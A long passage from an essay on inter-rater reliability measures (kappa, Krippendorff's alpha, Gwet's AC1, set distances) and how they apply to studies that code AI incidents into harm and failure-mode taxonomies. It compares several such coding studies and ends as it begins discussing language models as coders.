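Well-meaning coders can easily break the ban on discussion. If they talk through a case before recording their labels, their agreement reflects the conversation and doesn't show whether a third person with only the codebook would reach the same answer. For this reason, Third Bit's *Coding Schemes and Inter-Rater Reliability* calls kappa meaningless as a reliability measure for negotiated codes. Coders can still discuss their differences afterwards to produce a final set of labels, as long as the tester saves the first set.

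If coders can answer "cannot tell", a report should give their agreement both with and without the incidents that received that answer. Suppose at least one of two coders answers "cannot tell" for 30 of 100 incidents, and both do so for 10 of those. If they choose the same category for 63 of the other 70, they agree on 90% of the incidents that both could classify. If "cannot tell" counts as an answer like any other, they agree on 73% of all 100 incidents. The first figure is higher partly because it leaves out the hard cases.

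### From percent agreement to kappa

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 incidents involved financial loss. These are invented results:

| Table A: financial loss | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 40 | 8 | 48 |
| Coder 1: no | 7 | 45 | 52 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

The simplest measure is percent agreement:

Percent agreement = incidents with matching labels ÷ all incidents = (40 + 45) ÷ 100 = 85%

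Percent agreement is easy to understand and always worth reporting, but 0% is not the level expected by chance. Hayes and Krippendorff note that independent coders would almost never reach 0%, because they would have to disagree on every case. Two people who labelled these incidents at random, using "yes" as often as the coders did, would agree on about half of them.

Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got from that random level towards perfect agreement:

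Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

To find the expected agreement, the tester multiplies the two coders' rates for each category and adds the results. Coder 1 said "yes" to 48% of the incidents and Coder 2 to 47%, so the expected agreement is 0.48 × 0.47 + 0.52 × 0.53 = 0.501. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.501) ÷ (1 − 0.501) = 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than the coders' rates would produce by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

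Kappa suits two coders who both label every incident using unordered categories. One weakness is that it calculates the agreement expected by chance from how often each coder uses each category. Suppose two coders agree on "yes" for 20 incidents and on "no" for 40, and disagree about the other 40. If each says "yes" to half of the disputed incidents, kappa is 0.17. If Coder 1 says "yes" to all 40, kappa rises to 0.29, although Coder 1 is plainly using a looser definition. Hayes and Krippendorff object that kappa is lower when coders use the categories equally often, and they consider it unsuitable for judging the reliability of data.

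### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha avoids that problem by pooling all the labels before working out what chance would produce. It starts from disagreement:

Alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

For two coders and a yes/no question, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a short form:

Alpha = 1 − (n − 1) × disagreements ÷ (number of "yes" labels × number of "no" labels)

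Here n is the number of labels, which is twice the number of incidents. Table A has 95 "yes" labels, 105 "no" labels and 15 disagreements, so alpha is 1 − 199 × 15 ÷ (95 × 105) = 0.70. In the example with 40 disputed incidents, alpha is 0.17 no matter which coder said "yes" to each one.

Alpha also works with more than two coders and with missing labels. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four people label 12 items but leave out 7 of the 48 possible labels, and alpha is 0.743. The calculation drops one item because only one person labelled it, so there is no second label to compare. Alpha is therefore useful for incident databases, where volunteers may each code a different subset of the incidents.

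When two coders label everything, alpha approaches Scott's pi, which resembles Cohen's kappa but uses the coders' pooled rates, as Hayes and Krippendorff explain. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, treats alpha as equivalent to kappa in this case, which is not quite accurate. Alpha and kappa are nearly the same when the coders use each category about equally often, as in Table A.

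### Partial credit for ordered categories

Some facets have an order. If a codebook rates severity as none, minor, serious or fatal, a coder who chooses "serious" is closer to "fatal" than one who chooses "none". Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. A common choice is the quadratic weight:

Weight = 1 − (steps apart ÷ largest possible number of steps)²

With four levels, matching labels get a weight of 1, labels one step apart get 0.89, two steps 0.56 and three steps 0. The tester multiplies each cell of the table by its weight, for both observed and expected agreement, then uses the ordinary kappa formula. Linear weights (1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0) give less credit for labels one or two steps apart.

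The choice of weights can change alpha a lot. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political candidate, from sure loser to likely winner. Alpha was 0.76 when larger disagreements counted more and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally, because most were only one step apart. The tester should therefore choose the weights before seeing the labels. Weights make no sense for a facet such as entity in the MIT Causal Taxonomy, because "AI", "human" and "other" have no order.

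### Gwet's AC1

Gwet proposed AC1 for cases where one category dominates. It has the same form as kappa but a different expected agreement:

Expected agreement = sum over all categories of p × (1 − p), divided by (number of categories − 1)

Here p is a category's average share of the labels. For a yes/no question, this comes to 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" labels. In Table A that is 2 × 0.475 × 0.525 = 0.499, so AC1 is also 0.70.

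The formula reflects a different idea of chance, in which chance agreement arises from the hard cases. Gwet's example is two nurses who remain unsure about a patient after examining her and choose a priority level that her condition doesn't determine. On this view, expected agreement shouldn't be very high just because one category is common, and according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it can never exceed 0.5.

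### What happens with rare harms

Now suppose the same two coders decide whether each incident involved environmental damage:

| Table B: environmental damage | Coder 2: yes | Coder 2: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 1: yes | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Coder 1: no | 7 | 83 | 90 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

They again agree on 85 incidents and disagree on 15, but the other measures change:

| | Table A | Table B |
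|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Kappa falls because two coders who rarely say "yes" will usually both say "no" by chance. The expected agreement in Table B is 0.10 × 0.09 + 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.828, so 85% is barely better than chance. For AC1, the expected agreement is only 0.172, so the same 85% looks excellent.

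Kappa can be low even when coders agree on most items, which statisticians often call a paradox. In the extreme case, kappa is exactly zero whenever one coder gives every item the same label and the other doesn't. This happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media.

The 0.13 still matters. At least one coder answered "yes" for only 17 incidents, and the coders agreed on two of them. Each coder would therefore produce a very different list of environmental incidents.

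AC1 hides this. Menzner and Leidner warn that it can be positive even when coders label at random, and the effect is large at rates like these. Two people who each said "yes" to a random 9.5% of incidents could expect an AC1 of about 0.79, close to the 0.82 that the coders in Table B reached.

AC1 can still be useful. Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which it often varied less from sample to sample than kappa did, particularly in small samples with a dominant category. But they also cite the objection that AC1 measures something different from kappa, so switching to it doesn't correct kappa's result. They recommend choosing a main measure in advance and reporting at least one other.

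A low kappa doesn't prove that a definition is bad, because kappa can also be low when the harm is rare. Suppose two coders each recognise 90% of the incidents that involve a harm and correctly reject 90% of those that don't, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 82% of incidents however common the harm is, but kappa will be 0.64 if half the incidents involve the harm and 0.25 if only 5% do.

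The coders are equally skilled in both cases, but their "yes" labels are much less trustworthy when the harm is rare. Out of 1,000 incidents, 50 would involve the harm, and each coder would correctly label 45 of them "yes" but wrongly give the same label to 95 others. The drop in kappa therefore reflects a real problem for anyone who relies on those labels, but comparing the two kappas wouldn't show which definition is clearer. Stratified samples need care for the same reason, because a tester who deliberately filled half the sample with a rare harm would get a kappa of 0.64 when the figure for the whole database was 0.25.

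### Reporting each category separately

A facet with ten categories can have a respectable overall kappa because coders agree on the three common ones, even if they often disagree on the other seven. The tester should therefore turn each category into its own yes/no question and publish the four counts, as in Tables A and B, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Two more figures are easy to read:

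Positive agreement = 2 × both "yes" ÷ (2 × both "yes" + disagreements)

Negative agreement = 2 × both "no" ÷ (2 × both "no" + disagreements)

In Table A, positive agreement is 84% and negative agreement is 86%. In Table B they are 21% and 92%, so the coders agree well about which incidents had no environmental damage but poorly about which ones did.

Kappa or alpha for a single category should be reported with the category's counts. *RedactionBench* (2026) calculated alpha separately for each type of text that people might black out in a document. Alpha was low for types that people nearly always or almost never blacked out, even where raw agreement was high. A tester who ranked categories by alpha alone might rewrite a definition whose alpha is low only because it describes something rare.

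### When coders can choose several labels

Under multi-label coding, two coders may match partly. Suppose the codebook has nine types of harm, as AIAAIC's taxonomy does, and one coder labels an incident "psychological" and "reputational". A second coder who chooses only "psychological" has agreed on something. A set distance expresses how far apart the two answers are, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for completely different ones. Menzner and Leidner discuss three:

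- Hamming distance is the number of categories on which the coders differ, divided by the number of categories in the codebook.
- Jaccard distance is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap, calculated here between the two coders' sets of labels.
- MASI distance is similar but treats some partial matches more harshly. It multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, and by 1/3 if they overlap in some other way, then subtracts the result from 1.

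These are the distances from the first coder's answer:

| Second coder's labels | Hamming | Jaccard | MASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological, reputational | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Psychological | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Psychological, financial | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Financial | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, the coders chose none of the same types, yet the Hamming distance is only 0.33 because the six types that neither chose count as agreement. With AIAAIC's 69 specific harms instead of nine types, the same three differences would give a distance of 0.04.

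Menzner and Leidner describe three people who labelled news sentences using 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the average Hamming agreement was 89%, even though the first person chose two types that neither of the others chose.

Whether shared omissions should count as agreement depends on the task. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers who check a list of possible defects and leave nearly every box empty, where each empty box records a judgement that the defect is absent. A volunteer who reads a news story and picks two harms from a list of 69 has probably not considered the other 67. Jaccard or MASI distance is a better choice for the volunteer's labels, and MASI suits a tester who wants to penalize a substituted label more than a missing one.

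None of these distances corrects for chance. To correct for it, the tester puts the distance into the formula for alpha. In that formula, the observed disagreement is the average distance between two coders' answers to the same incident, and the expected disagreement is the average distance between any two answers in the study.

An overall alpha can still hide poor agreement on a rare harm. Menzner and Leidner show that alpha with Hamming distance is, apart from a small adjustment, a weighted average of the separate labels' alphas, in which very rare and very common labels count for less. If the labels in Tables A and B were the only two in a multi-label study, the overall alpha would be 0.55, which describes neither the fairly reliable label nor the unreliable one.

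### How many incidents to code

A coefficient from a sample is only an estimate. For kappa, this formula gives an approximate 95% margin:

Margin = 1.96 × √(observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) ÷ number of incidents) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

With the proportions in Table A, the margin shrinks slowly as the sample grows:

| Incidents | Margin around a kappa of 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
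| 50 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 200 | 0.10 |
| 400 | 0.07 |

With 100 incidents, the true kappa could plausibly be between 0.56 and 0.84. With 10, the calculated range extends from 0.26 to above 1, but kappa can't exceed 1, so the approximation is unreliable for a sample that small. A study of 10 incidents can reveal a confusing definition but is too small to establish that a taxonomy is reliable.

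The simple formula is also inaccurate for rare categories. For Table B it gives a margin of 0.41, while a fuller formula gives about 0.26. Even with the smaller margin, the range runs from −0.13 to 0.39, because so few incidents had a "yes" from either coder. For rare harms, precision depends more on the number of incidents that involve the harm than on the size of the sample.

Bootstrapping avoids most of these formulas. Usually, a computer draws a new sample of the same size from the coded incidents, allowing repeats, and recalculates the coefficient. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Hayes and Krippendorff use a version that redraws pairs of labels. For the newspaper ratings with an alpha of 0.76, this version gave an interval of 0.71 to 0.81.

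These intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of incidents but not from the choice of coders. Two coders may agree because they happen to think alike, and having them code another 1,000 incidents won't reveal that. If the conclusion is meant to apply to everyone who might use the taxonomy, adding a third and fourth coder may help more than adding incidents.

### What counts as good agreement

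Landis and Koch (1977) proposed the best-known labels for kappa:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| Up to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

They offered the scale as a useful guide but acknowledged that it was arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The usual cut-offs for Krippendorff's alpha are stricter. Data with an alpha of at least 0.80 count as reliable, while data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80 support only tentative conclusions. The 0.70 in Table A is therefore "substantial" on the first scale but supports only tentative conclusions on the second.

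The labels on the Landis and Koch scale don't carry over between measures. The agreement in Table B would be "slight" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1 at all.

The thresholds of 0.667 and 0.80 are conventions, and the right standard depends on how much harm a wrong label would do. A kappa of 0.5 can be good enough for a researcher looking for interesting cases to read. A regulator comparing two companies' incident rates would need much better agreement, especially if the difference between the companies was small.

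A study that uses a cut-off should compare the whole interval with it. Hayes and Krippendorff did this for the newspaper ratings, and estimated a probability of about 1% that the true alpha was below 0.70 and about 95% that it was below 0.80. With the proportions in Table A, the estimate is so close to 0.667 that it would take roughly 1,800 incidents to put the lower end of the interval above that value. If the coders had agreed on 90% of the incidents, giving a kappa of 0.80, about 80 incidents would have been enough.

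### The dispute over correcting for chance

Some safety researchers reject chance correction altogether. *Measurement issues in taxonomic reliability* (Ross, Wallace and Davies, 2004) discusses it as one of three problems in how people test schemes for classifying accidents.

The objection to subtracting "chance" agreement, as kappa does, is that coders don't guess. They read a report, apply what they know and make a decision, so agreement between them is what the codebook was meant to produce. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2011) summarise this argument in *Coding ATC Incident Data Using HFACS*. The journal later retracted the paper, but the argument doesn't depend on its data. They also complain that kappa changes with how common each category is, so people can rarely compare it across studies.

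In *Reliable Qualitative Data for Safety and Risk Management*, critics Ross and Plunkett (2004) still insist that coders must agree about individual cases. They describe two sets of codes for the root causes of incidents. The overall patterns in the two sets had a correlation of 0.837, but the coders had agreed on only 42% of the cases. This can happen because two people can each attribute 30 incidents to poor training without choosing the same 30.

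As an alternative, the critics use an index of concordance, which is the number of agreements divided by the total number of agreements and disagreements. For a single category, the index excludes incidents that neither coder put in that category. Wallace and Ross also recommend simple conditional probabilities, such as the chance that one coder chooses a category given that another did.

Defenders of chance correction can reply that it doesn't assume coders guess. Krippendorff defines an alpha of zero as the point where labels bear no relation to the incidents, and alpha measures where the actual coders fall between that point and perfect agreement. Without such a reference point, 85% agreement is hard to interpret, because unrelated labels would have matched about 50% of the time in Table A and about 83% in Table B.

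The objection applies more strongly to the exact size of the correction. Guggenmoos-Holzmann (1996), in *The Meaning of Kappa*, divides cases into clear ones, on which a rater always gives the same answer, and unclear ones, on which the answer varies at random. Kappa correctly estimates the share of clear cases only if raters say "yes" to the unclear ones as often as to the clear ones. There is often no reason to expect this, since a careful coder might say "no" whenever a report is vague.

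In one of Guggenmoos-Holzmann's examples, a pathologist examined 70 prostate samples for cancer three times each. Kappa was 0.79, but the estimated share of clear cases was 0.65, with a large margin of error. Detecting this difference required the third reading, which made it possible to estimate how the pathologist treated unclear samples instead of assuming it.

The same reasoning limits how many incidents in Table B could have been clear, even without a third coder. Suppose 45 of the 100 incidents were unclear and each coder independently said "yes" to 21% of them. We would expect about 15 disagreements and two incidents where both said "yes" by luck, which accounts for every "yes" in the table. If fewer incidents were unclear, the coders would have to say "yes" to a larger share of them to produce 15 disagreements, and they would then agree on "yes" by luck in more than two incidents,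 which is more than the table shows. So if the coders treated unclear cases alike, and we take the counts at face value, at most about 55% of the incidents were clear. Kappa's 13% may well be too low, but an AC1 of 0.82 can't mean that the coders had a firm shared basis for 82% of their answers.

Table B also does poorly on the critics' own measures. For the "yes" label, the index of concordance is 40 ÷ 55 = 73% in Table A and 2 ÷ 17 = 12% in Table B. When Coder 1 chose "yes", Coder 2 did the same 83% of the time in Table A and 20% of the time in Table B. Wang and colleagues cite Wallace and Ross for a minimum of 70% agreement, which Table A would meet and Table B would fall far below.

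The two sides therefore disagree less about this example than their arguments suggest. Overall percent agreement and AC1 make Table B look good because they give full credit for the 83 incidents where both coders said "no". A tester who publishes the four counts for each category doesn't have to settle the philosophical question, because readers on either side can see that both coders said "yes" for only two incidents.

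## How far people have agreed when coding AI incidents

Several teams have measured how well people agree when they code AI incidents, and their coefficients run from 0.31 to 1.00, which is perfect agreement. Much of that range may have little to do with how well the taxonomies work, because the teams gave their coders different tasks and records and used different formulas.

### The study of incidents involving children

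Jiao and colleagues ran the most informative of these tests. Of their 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database, so the coders relied mostly on news reports. For each incident, they recorded a harm to individuals, a harm to the wider population and one primary failure mode (the mechanism most directly involved in the harm). If the reports didn't confirm that the harm had fully happened, the coders used a "worst-case flag" to record what could plausibly have happened.

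Two members of the team labelled incidents separately and then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement on a random sample of 150 incidents was 0.73 (alpha) for harm categories, 0.67 (alpha) for failure modes, and 0.58 (kappa) for worst-case flags.

Jiao and colleagues don't report percent agreement or confidence intervals. The published totals for each category allow rough estimates of both, if we assume that the sample had about the same mix of cases as the whole collection:

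| | Alpha | Estimated agreement | Estimated 95% interval for alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories | 0.73 | 81% | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| Failure modes | 0.67 | 73% | 0.58 to 0.76 |

The estimates for harm use the totals for harm to individuals, because the team gives a single alpha for both kinds of harm. The intervals overlap so much that the study is only weak evidence that harms are easier to code than failure modes. The team could probably have narrowed the intervals with little extra work, because the two coders apparently labelled most of the collection separately. Using all those labels would have cut the margin from about 0.09 to about 0.03.

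The coders agreed least on two boundaries between failure modes. One separates "violation of contextual norms" from "governance or regulatory noncompliance". Snap put a chatbot in an app with many young users, and the chatbot discussed age-inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The team treats this as a violation of contextual norms. The team's example of noncompliance is Amazon, which kept children's voice recordings after their parents asked for them to be deleted. A US regulator took action against Amazon, so a coder could cite a rule. When no regulator has acted, the coder has to decide whether a company broke the law or only acted inappropriately, and it may well have done both.

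The other boundary, between improper and malicious use, depends on motive. If a student clones a teacher's voice as a joke, for example, a news story may not include the motive. Even if it does, coders can disagree about how cruel a joke must be to count as malicious.

These disputes affect some of the study's findings more than others. Violation of contextual norms is the most common failure mode, with 398 incidents, while noncompliance has 227. If coders moved 86 of the 398 to noncompliance, the order would reverse. But both belong to the broader family of deployment failures, so moving incidents between them wouldn't change that family's total of 779. Improper and malicious use also belong to one family, so moving incidents between those two wouldn't change its total either. The finding that deployment failures greatly outnumber the model's 196 technical failures is therefore probably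 more reliable than the ranking of individual failure modes.

Relying on the families isn't completely safe, because similar incidents can also end up in different ones. Among the 447 incidents involving the sexualisation or sexual exploitation of children, the coders chose violation of contextual norms for 138, malicious use for 100 and noncompliance for 78. Some of these incidents do differ, but someone who makes an abusive image has surely violated a norm as well as acted maliciously. Jiao and colleagues sensibly treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional.

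The kappa of 0.58 for worst-case flags is harder to interpret, because the team doesn't report how often the coders flagged incidents. It would mean they agreed on about 79% of incidents if each coder flagged half of them, but about 92% if each flagged a tenth.

All three coefficients measure agreement between the labels the coders assigned separately, before discussion, not the final labels. Discussion probably corrected simple oversights, but another pair of coders might have settled the contested cases differently. A second pair could test this by coding the same 150 incidents and comparing its final labels with the first pair's.

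### Testing by AIAAIC and CSET

AIAAIC's testing involved more people but produced less usable evidence about agreement. In nine rounds between February and April 2024, volunteers made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, about 26 per incident. Abercrombie and colleagues describe a purpose-built tool that showed every volunteer's choices and calculated an alpha for each incident. The group used low alphas to find definitions that needed rewriting. It expected the average alpha to rise as the taxonomy improved, but never to reach 1.

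The account of this testing gives no alpha values. Even a rising alpha would be hard to interpret, since the definitions may have improved or the volunteers may have learned how their colleagues think. Having new coders apply the final definitions to new incidents could distinguish between these explanations, but Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the working group has tested the taxonomy.

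The AIAAIC figures also wouldn't be directly comparable with those from the child-related study. Alpha normally compares disagreement within incidents to disagreement across the whole set, and that comparison can't be made with only one incident. The tool presumably treats each possible harm as a separate yes-or-no question instead. Thirty-nine incidents are also few for testing 69 specific harms, even though one incident can involve several.

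CSET may already have better evidence. Its annotators classify each incident independently before peer review, and the AI Incident Database has a separate page for one set of labels, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*. If the second annotator's labels are available in the same form, anyone can match the two sets by incident number and calculate agreement for each field. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* counts 214 incidents. With that many, the margin around a kappa of 0.70 would be about 0.10.

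Whoever does this should first confirm that the files contain the annotators' original answers. If the annotators corrected their own files after peer review, agreement will look too high. CSET's taxonomy separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. Separate results for these fields would show whether the same two people agree less about violated rights than about physical injuries, and less about possible harm than about actual harm.

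### Four smaller tests

In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy for reporting attacks on AI systems. Two of them tried it on 16 incidents and revised it, and then three of them tagged five incidents from existing databases. Because the coders could write their own tags, the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags the coders had in common divided by the number of different tags they used in total. It ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71, which is about what two people would score if they each used 12 tags and had 10 in common.

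The index doesn't correct for chance, and five incidents are too few to support the team's description of the agreement as good. The three coders differed most on the fields for harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. They also disagreed about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, and the team knows of no standard procedure for deciding this.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, two researchers checked the labels a language model had given to 60 Reddit posts. The model had assigned 129 labels in total, from a list of 59 AI harms. The researchers judged whether all, some or none of each post's labels were correct. They gave the same answer for 43 posts (71.7%), with an AC1 of 0.645 and a kappa of 0.31. The research team attributes the disagreements to vague posts and fluid boundaries between harms.

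This measures whether the researchers agreed about the model's labels, not whether they would have chosen the same categories themselves. Suppose a user complains that a chatbot gave incorrect tax advice, and the model labels the post "factual hallucinations". Both researchers might accept that label, even if one would have chosen "calculation errors" without seeing it. The researchers also judged only the labels that the model had assigned, so this didn't test whether they would have added the same missing ones.

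*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) sorted 156 serious incidents at Microsoft, in a service that runs AI models for customers, into four categories. These were failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations and the inference engine, which is the software that executes requests to a model. Two people tested a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents. After revisions, five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each, and the team independently relabelled a random 31 incidents. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

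The reported agreement of "≈90%" doesn't quite fit the kappa of 0.89. Given how common each category was, that kappa corresponds to 29 matches out of 31, or 94%, while 28 matches (90%) would give about 0.83. A single incident can therefore change kappa by about 0.06. The paper also doesn't specify whether a different engineer always did the second labelling.

For incidents with several causes, the coders also had a rule to choose the one mentioned first in the incident summary. Two people who follow this rule will usually agree, but the first cause mentioned may not be the most important, so the rule probably makes the labels more consistent without making them more accurate.

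*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures in products built on language models into six classes based on which part of the system failed, such as infrastructure, evaluation, or safety and compliance. An engineer at Meta received the class definitions and descriptions of 20 incidents, and chose the same class as Bajaj for all 20. The engineer hadn't worked on the taxonomy, although Bajaj discloses that the study cites the engineer's paper.

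Even with 20 matches out of 20, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 15%, which would mean a kappa of around 0.81. The incident descriptions may also have made the task easy. For an accident involving a Waymo robotaxi, both coders chose "evaluation" because the description gave a gap in the evaluation data as the cause. A simple keyword program reproduced 49 of Bajaj's 50 labels for the full collection. Bajaj wrote the program's patterns using the same incidents, so this isn't a fair test of the program, but it suggests that the descriptions contain strong hints.

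The engineer considered four of the 20 incidents ambiguous. Two involved false legal advice or citations, which fit one class by their mechanism (the model generated false information) and another by their consequence (legal liability). Both coders classified them by consequence. The agreement is encouraging, but a third person could reasonably have classified them by mechanism.

### Why the results can't be ranked

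The table lists the studies that report an agreement figure. It leaves out the MIT pilot, whose two human reviewers coded only ten incidents and served mainly as a baseline for language models.

| Study | What the coders labelled | Coders | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, harms | 150 incidents, mostly from news | Two team members | 11 categories for each kind of harm | Alpha 0.73 |
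| Same study, failure modes | Same incidents | Same coders | At least 10 | Alpha 0.67 |
| Same study, worst-case flags | Same incidents | Same coders | 2 | Kappa 0.58 |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5 security incidents | Three authors | Open tags | Mean Jaccard 0.71 |
| *Move Fast and Mend Things* | A model's labels for 60 Reddit posts | Two researchers | 3 | 71.7% agreement, AC1 0.645, kappa 0.31 |
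| Ranganathan and colleagues | 31 internal incidents | Company engineers | 4 | Kappa 0.89 |
| Bajaj | 20 described incidents | The author and one outside engineer | 6 | Kappa 1.00 |

The numbers in the last column can't be ranked against each other because they aren't on the same scale. Percent agreement was nearly the same for the failure modes in the child-related study (an estimated 73%) and the Reddit labels (a reported 71.7%), yet the first had an alpha of 0.67 and the second a kappa of 0.31. The main reason is the agreement expected by chance. The failure modes were spread over many categories, so chance would produce only about 18% agreement. For the Reddit labels, chance agreement is about 59% under kappa's formula, because the researchers gave one answer so often, but about 20% under AC1's. This is why AC1 is twice as high as kappa for the same 60 posts.

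The Reddit team's other checks show that even the order can depend on the coefficient:

| Task (100 posts each) | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the model correctly decided whether a post described an AI harm? | 90% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Was the model's summary factual? | 92% | 0.29 | 0.91 |

The researchers' agreement was much higher on the first task when measured by kappa, but higher on the second when measured by AC1. Kappa was low on the second task because nearly all the summaries were factual. As with rare harms, when almost every item gets the same label, the agreement expected by chance is high, which lowers kappa.

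The Jaccard figure of 0.71 is close to the alpha of 0.73 only by coincidence. Nobody knows what Jaccard index three people would have reached by picking plausible tags without reading the incidents carefully. Coders can also copy some fields, such as the incident's date, straight from a report. If the index includes these fields, it will be higher than the agreement on anything that requires judgement.

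A fair comparison of taxonomies would have the same coders apply each one to the same incidents, but none of these studies did that. The comparisons between facets in the child-related study come closest, because they involve the same coders, incidents and reports.

### What might explain the spread

Having more categories doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to agreement. In the child-related study, the worst-case flags gave coders only two options but had the lowest coefficient, although that may be partly because flags were rare. Agreement was also slightly higher with Bajaj's six classes than with the four at Microsoft, but the samples are too small for that difference to mean much.

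Whether a question is technical or moral seems to explain only some of the differences in agreement. Engineers agreed about timeouts and faulty machines, while the coders of child-related incidents disagreed about norms and malice, and the security experts disagreed about harm. But "safety and compliance" was one of the largest classes in Bajaj's collection, and the two coders agreed on every case they both labelled. In the child-related study, coders agreed at least as much on harm categories as on failure modes, even though failure modes sound more technical.

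I think a better distinction is between what a report states and what a coder has to infer.

In one of Jiao and colleagues' cases, the harm was easier to classify than the failure mode. An AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. What happened to the student was clear from the reports, so the coders needed only a rule for classifying it. They chose loss of rights and freedoms over physical harm because the student wasn't injured. For the failure mode, they chose a reliability failure but noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before armed police responded, so another coder could reasonably blame inadequate oversight.

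This would also explain why detailed records seem to help. The Microsoft team had error logs and written reviews of each incident, and Bajaj's descriptions sometimes named the cause. Someone coding from a newspaper often has neither. This explanation probably fits the results best of those considered here, but the evidence is weak because the studies with the most detailed records also had technical categories and small samples.

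A researcher could fairly easily test whether coders disagree about causes because of the news reports or because of the definitions. They could choose incidents that have both news coverage and a court ruling or official investigation, then randomly give coders one kind of source or the other. If coders agree more on causes when they read the ruling or investigation, the news reports explain at least part of the disagreement. If they don't, the definitions are a more likely cause.

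The choice of coders can't easily explain the spread in agreement, because members of the taxonomy's team helped with the coding in every study in the table. The only coder known to be from outside a team worked on the study with the perfect score. But team members may have raised agreement in every study, since they know things that aren't in the codebook. The security study suggests that background can matter even within a team, since its three coders were all authors and disagreed most where their expertise differed.

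How the incidents were chosen probably affected agreement too. Jiao and colleagues drew their 150 incidents at random, so they would have included vague and awkward cases in roughly the usual proportion. Bajaj chose 20 failures to cover five of the six classes, drawing on documented cases in sources such as court records, regulatory filings and company reviews. The Reddit team made sure that every label appeared at least once, which gives rare and possibly difficult labels more weight than a random sample would. The Microsoft sample was random but included only incidents serious enough for engineers to have investigated.

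### A comparison with aviation

Aviation has a much longer history of classifying accidents. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human contributions to an accident into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, poor supervision and organisational influences. Each level has its own categories. In 2011, Olsen found low consensus among air traffic controllers and specialists when they coded with these categories.

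Coders have to infer a lot to choose a category. Suppose an air traffic controller fails to notice that a pilot has repeated an altitude incorrectly. The controller may have misheard, stopped paying attention or been too tired to concentrate, and each explanation leads to a different category. Coders could confirm from a recording what the pilot said and still not know why the controller missed the error.

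This is a reason to doubt that better reports would solve the problem for AI incidents. Aviation incident reports usually contain more about what people did than newspaper stories do, but coders still have to infer why they did it. More detail will help most with questions with observable answers, such as whether a server ran out of memory. It may help less with judging whether a company was negligent or a user was malicious.

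Olsen's coders were controllers and specialists, the kind of people who might have to use HFACS at work. Most of the AI studies, by contrast, relied on people who had helped write or refine the categories, so the AI results may be closer to a best case than to what auditors or database editors would achieve with only a codebook.

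## Using language models as coders

Human coding is slow. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's page *How is AI harming us?*, CSET's human-coded labels cover 214 incidents, whereas the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model, has labels for 1,600. Mylius, who developed the tracker's classification tool, says a model can also relabel every old incident when someone publishes or revises a taxonomy, so researchers can compare data that people had coded under different systems.

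### What a good score can mean

A model's labels can look reliable in different ways. Self-consistency is how often a model gives the same label when rerun on the same incident. Agreement with people is how closely its labels match those of human coders. Whether the categories are sound is a separate question, which depends on whether they are distinct, cover the field and capture what they are named for.

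A model that labelled every incident "lack of robustness" would be perfectly self-consistent but would often disagree with human coders. A better model might agree with them almost perfectly even if the taxonomy mixed causes with harms, because the model and the coders had learned the same arbitrary rule for choosing between the two.

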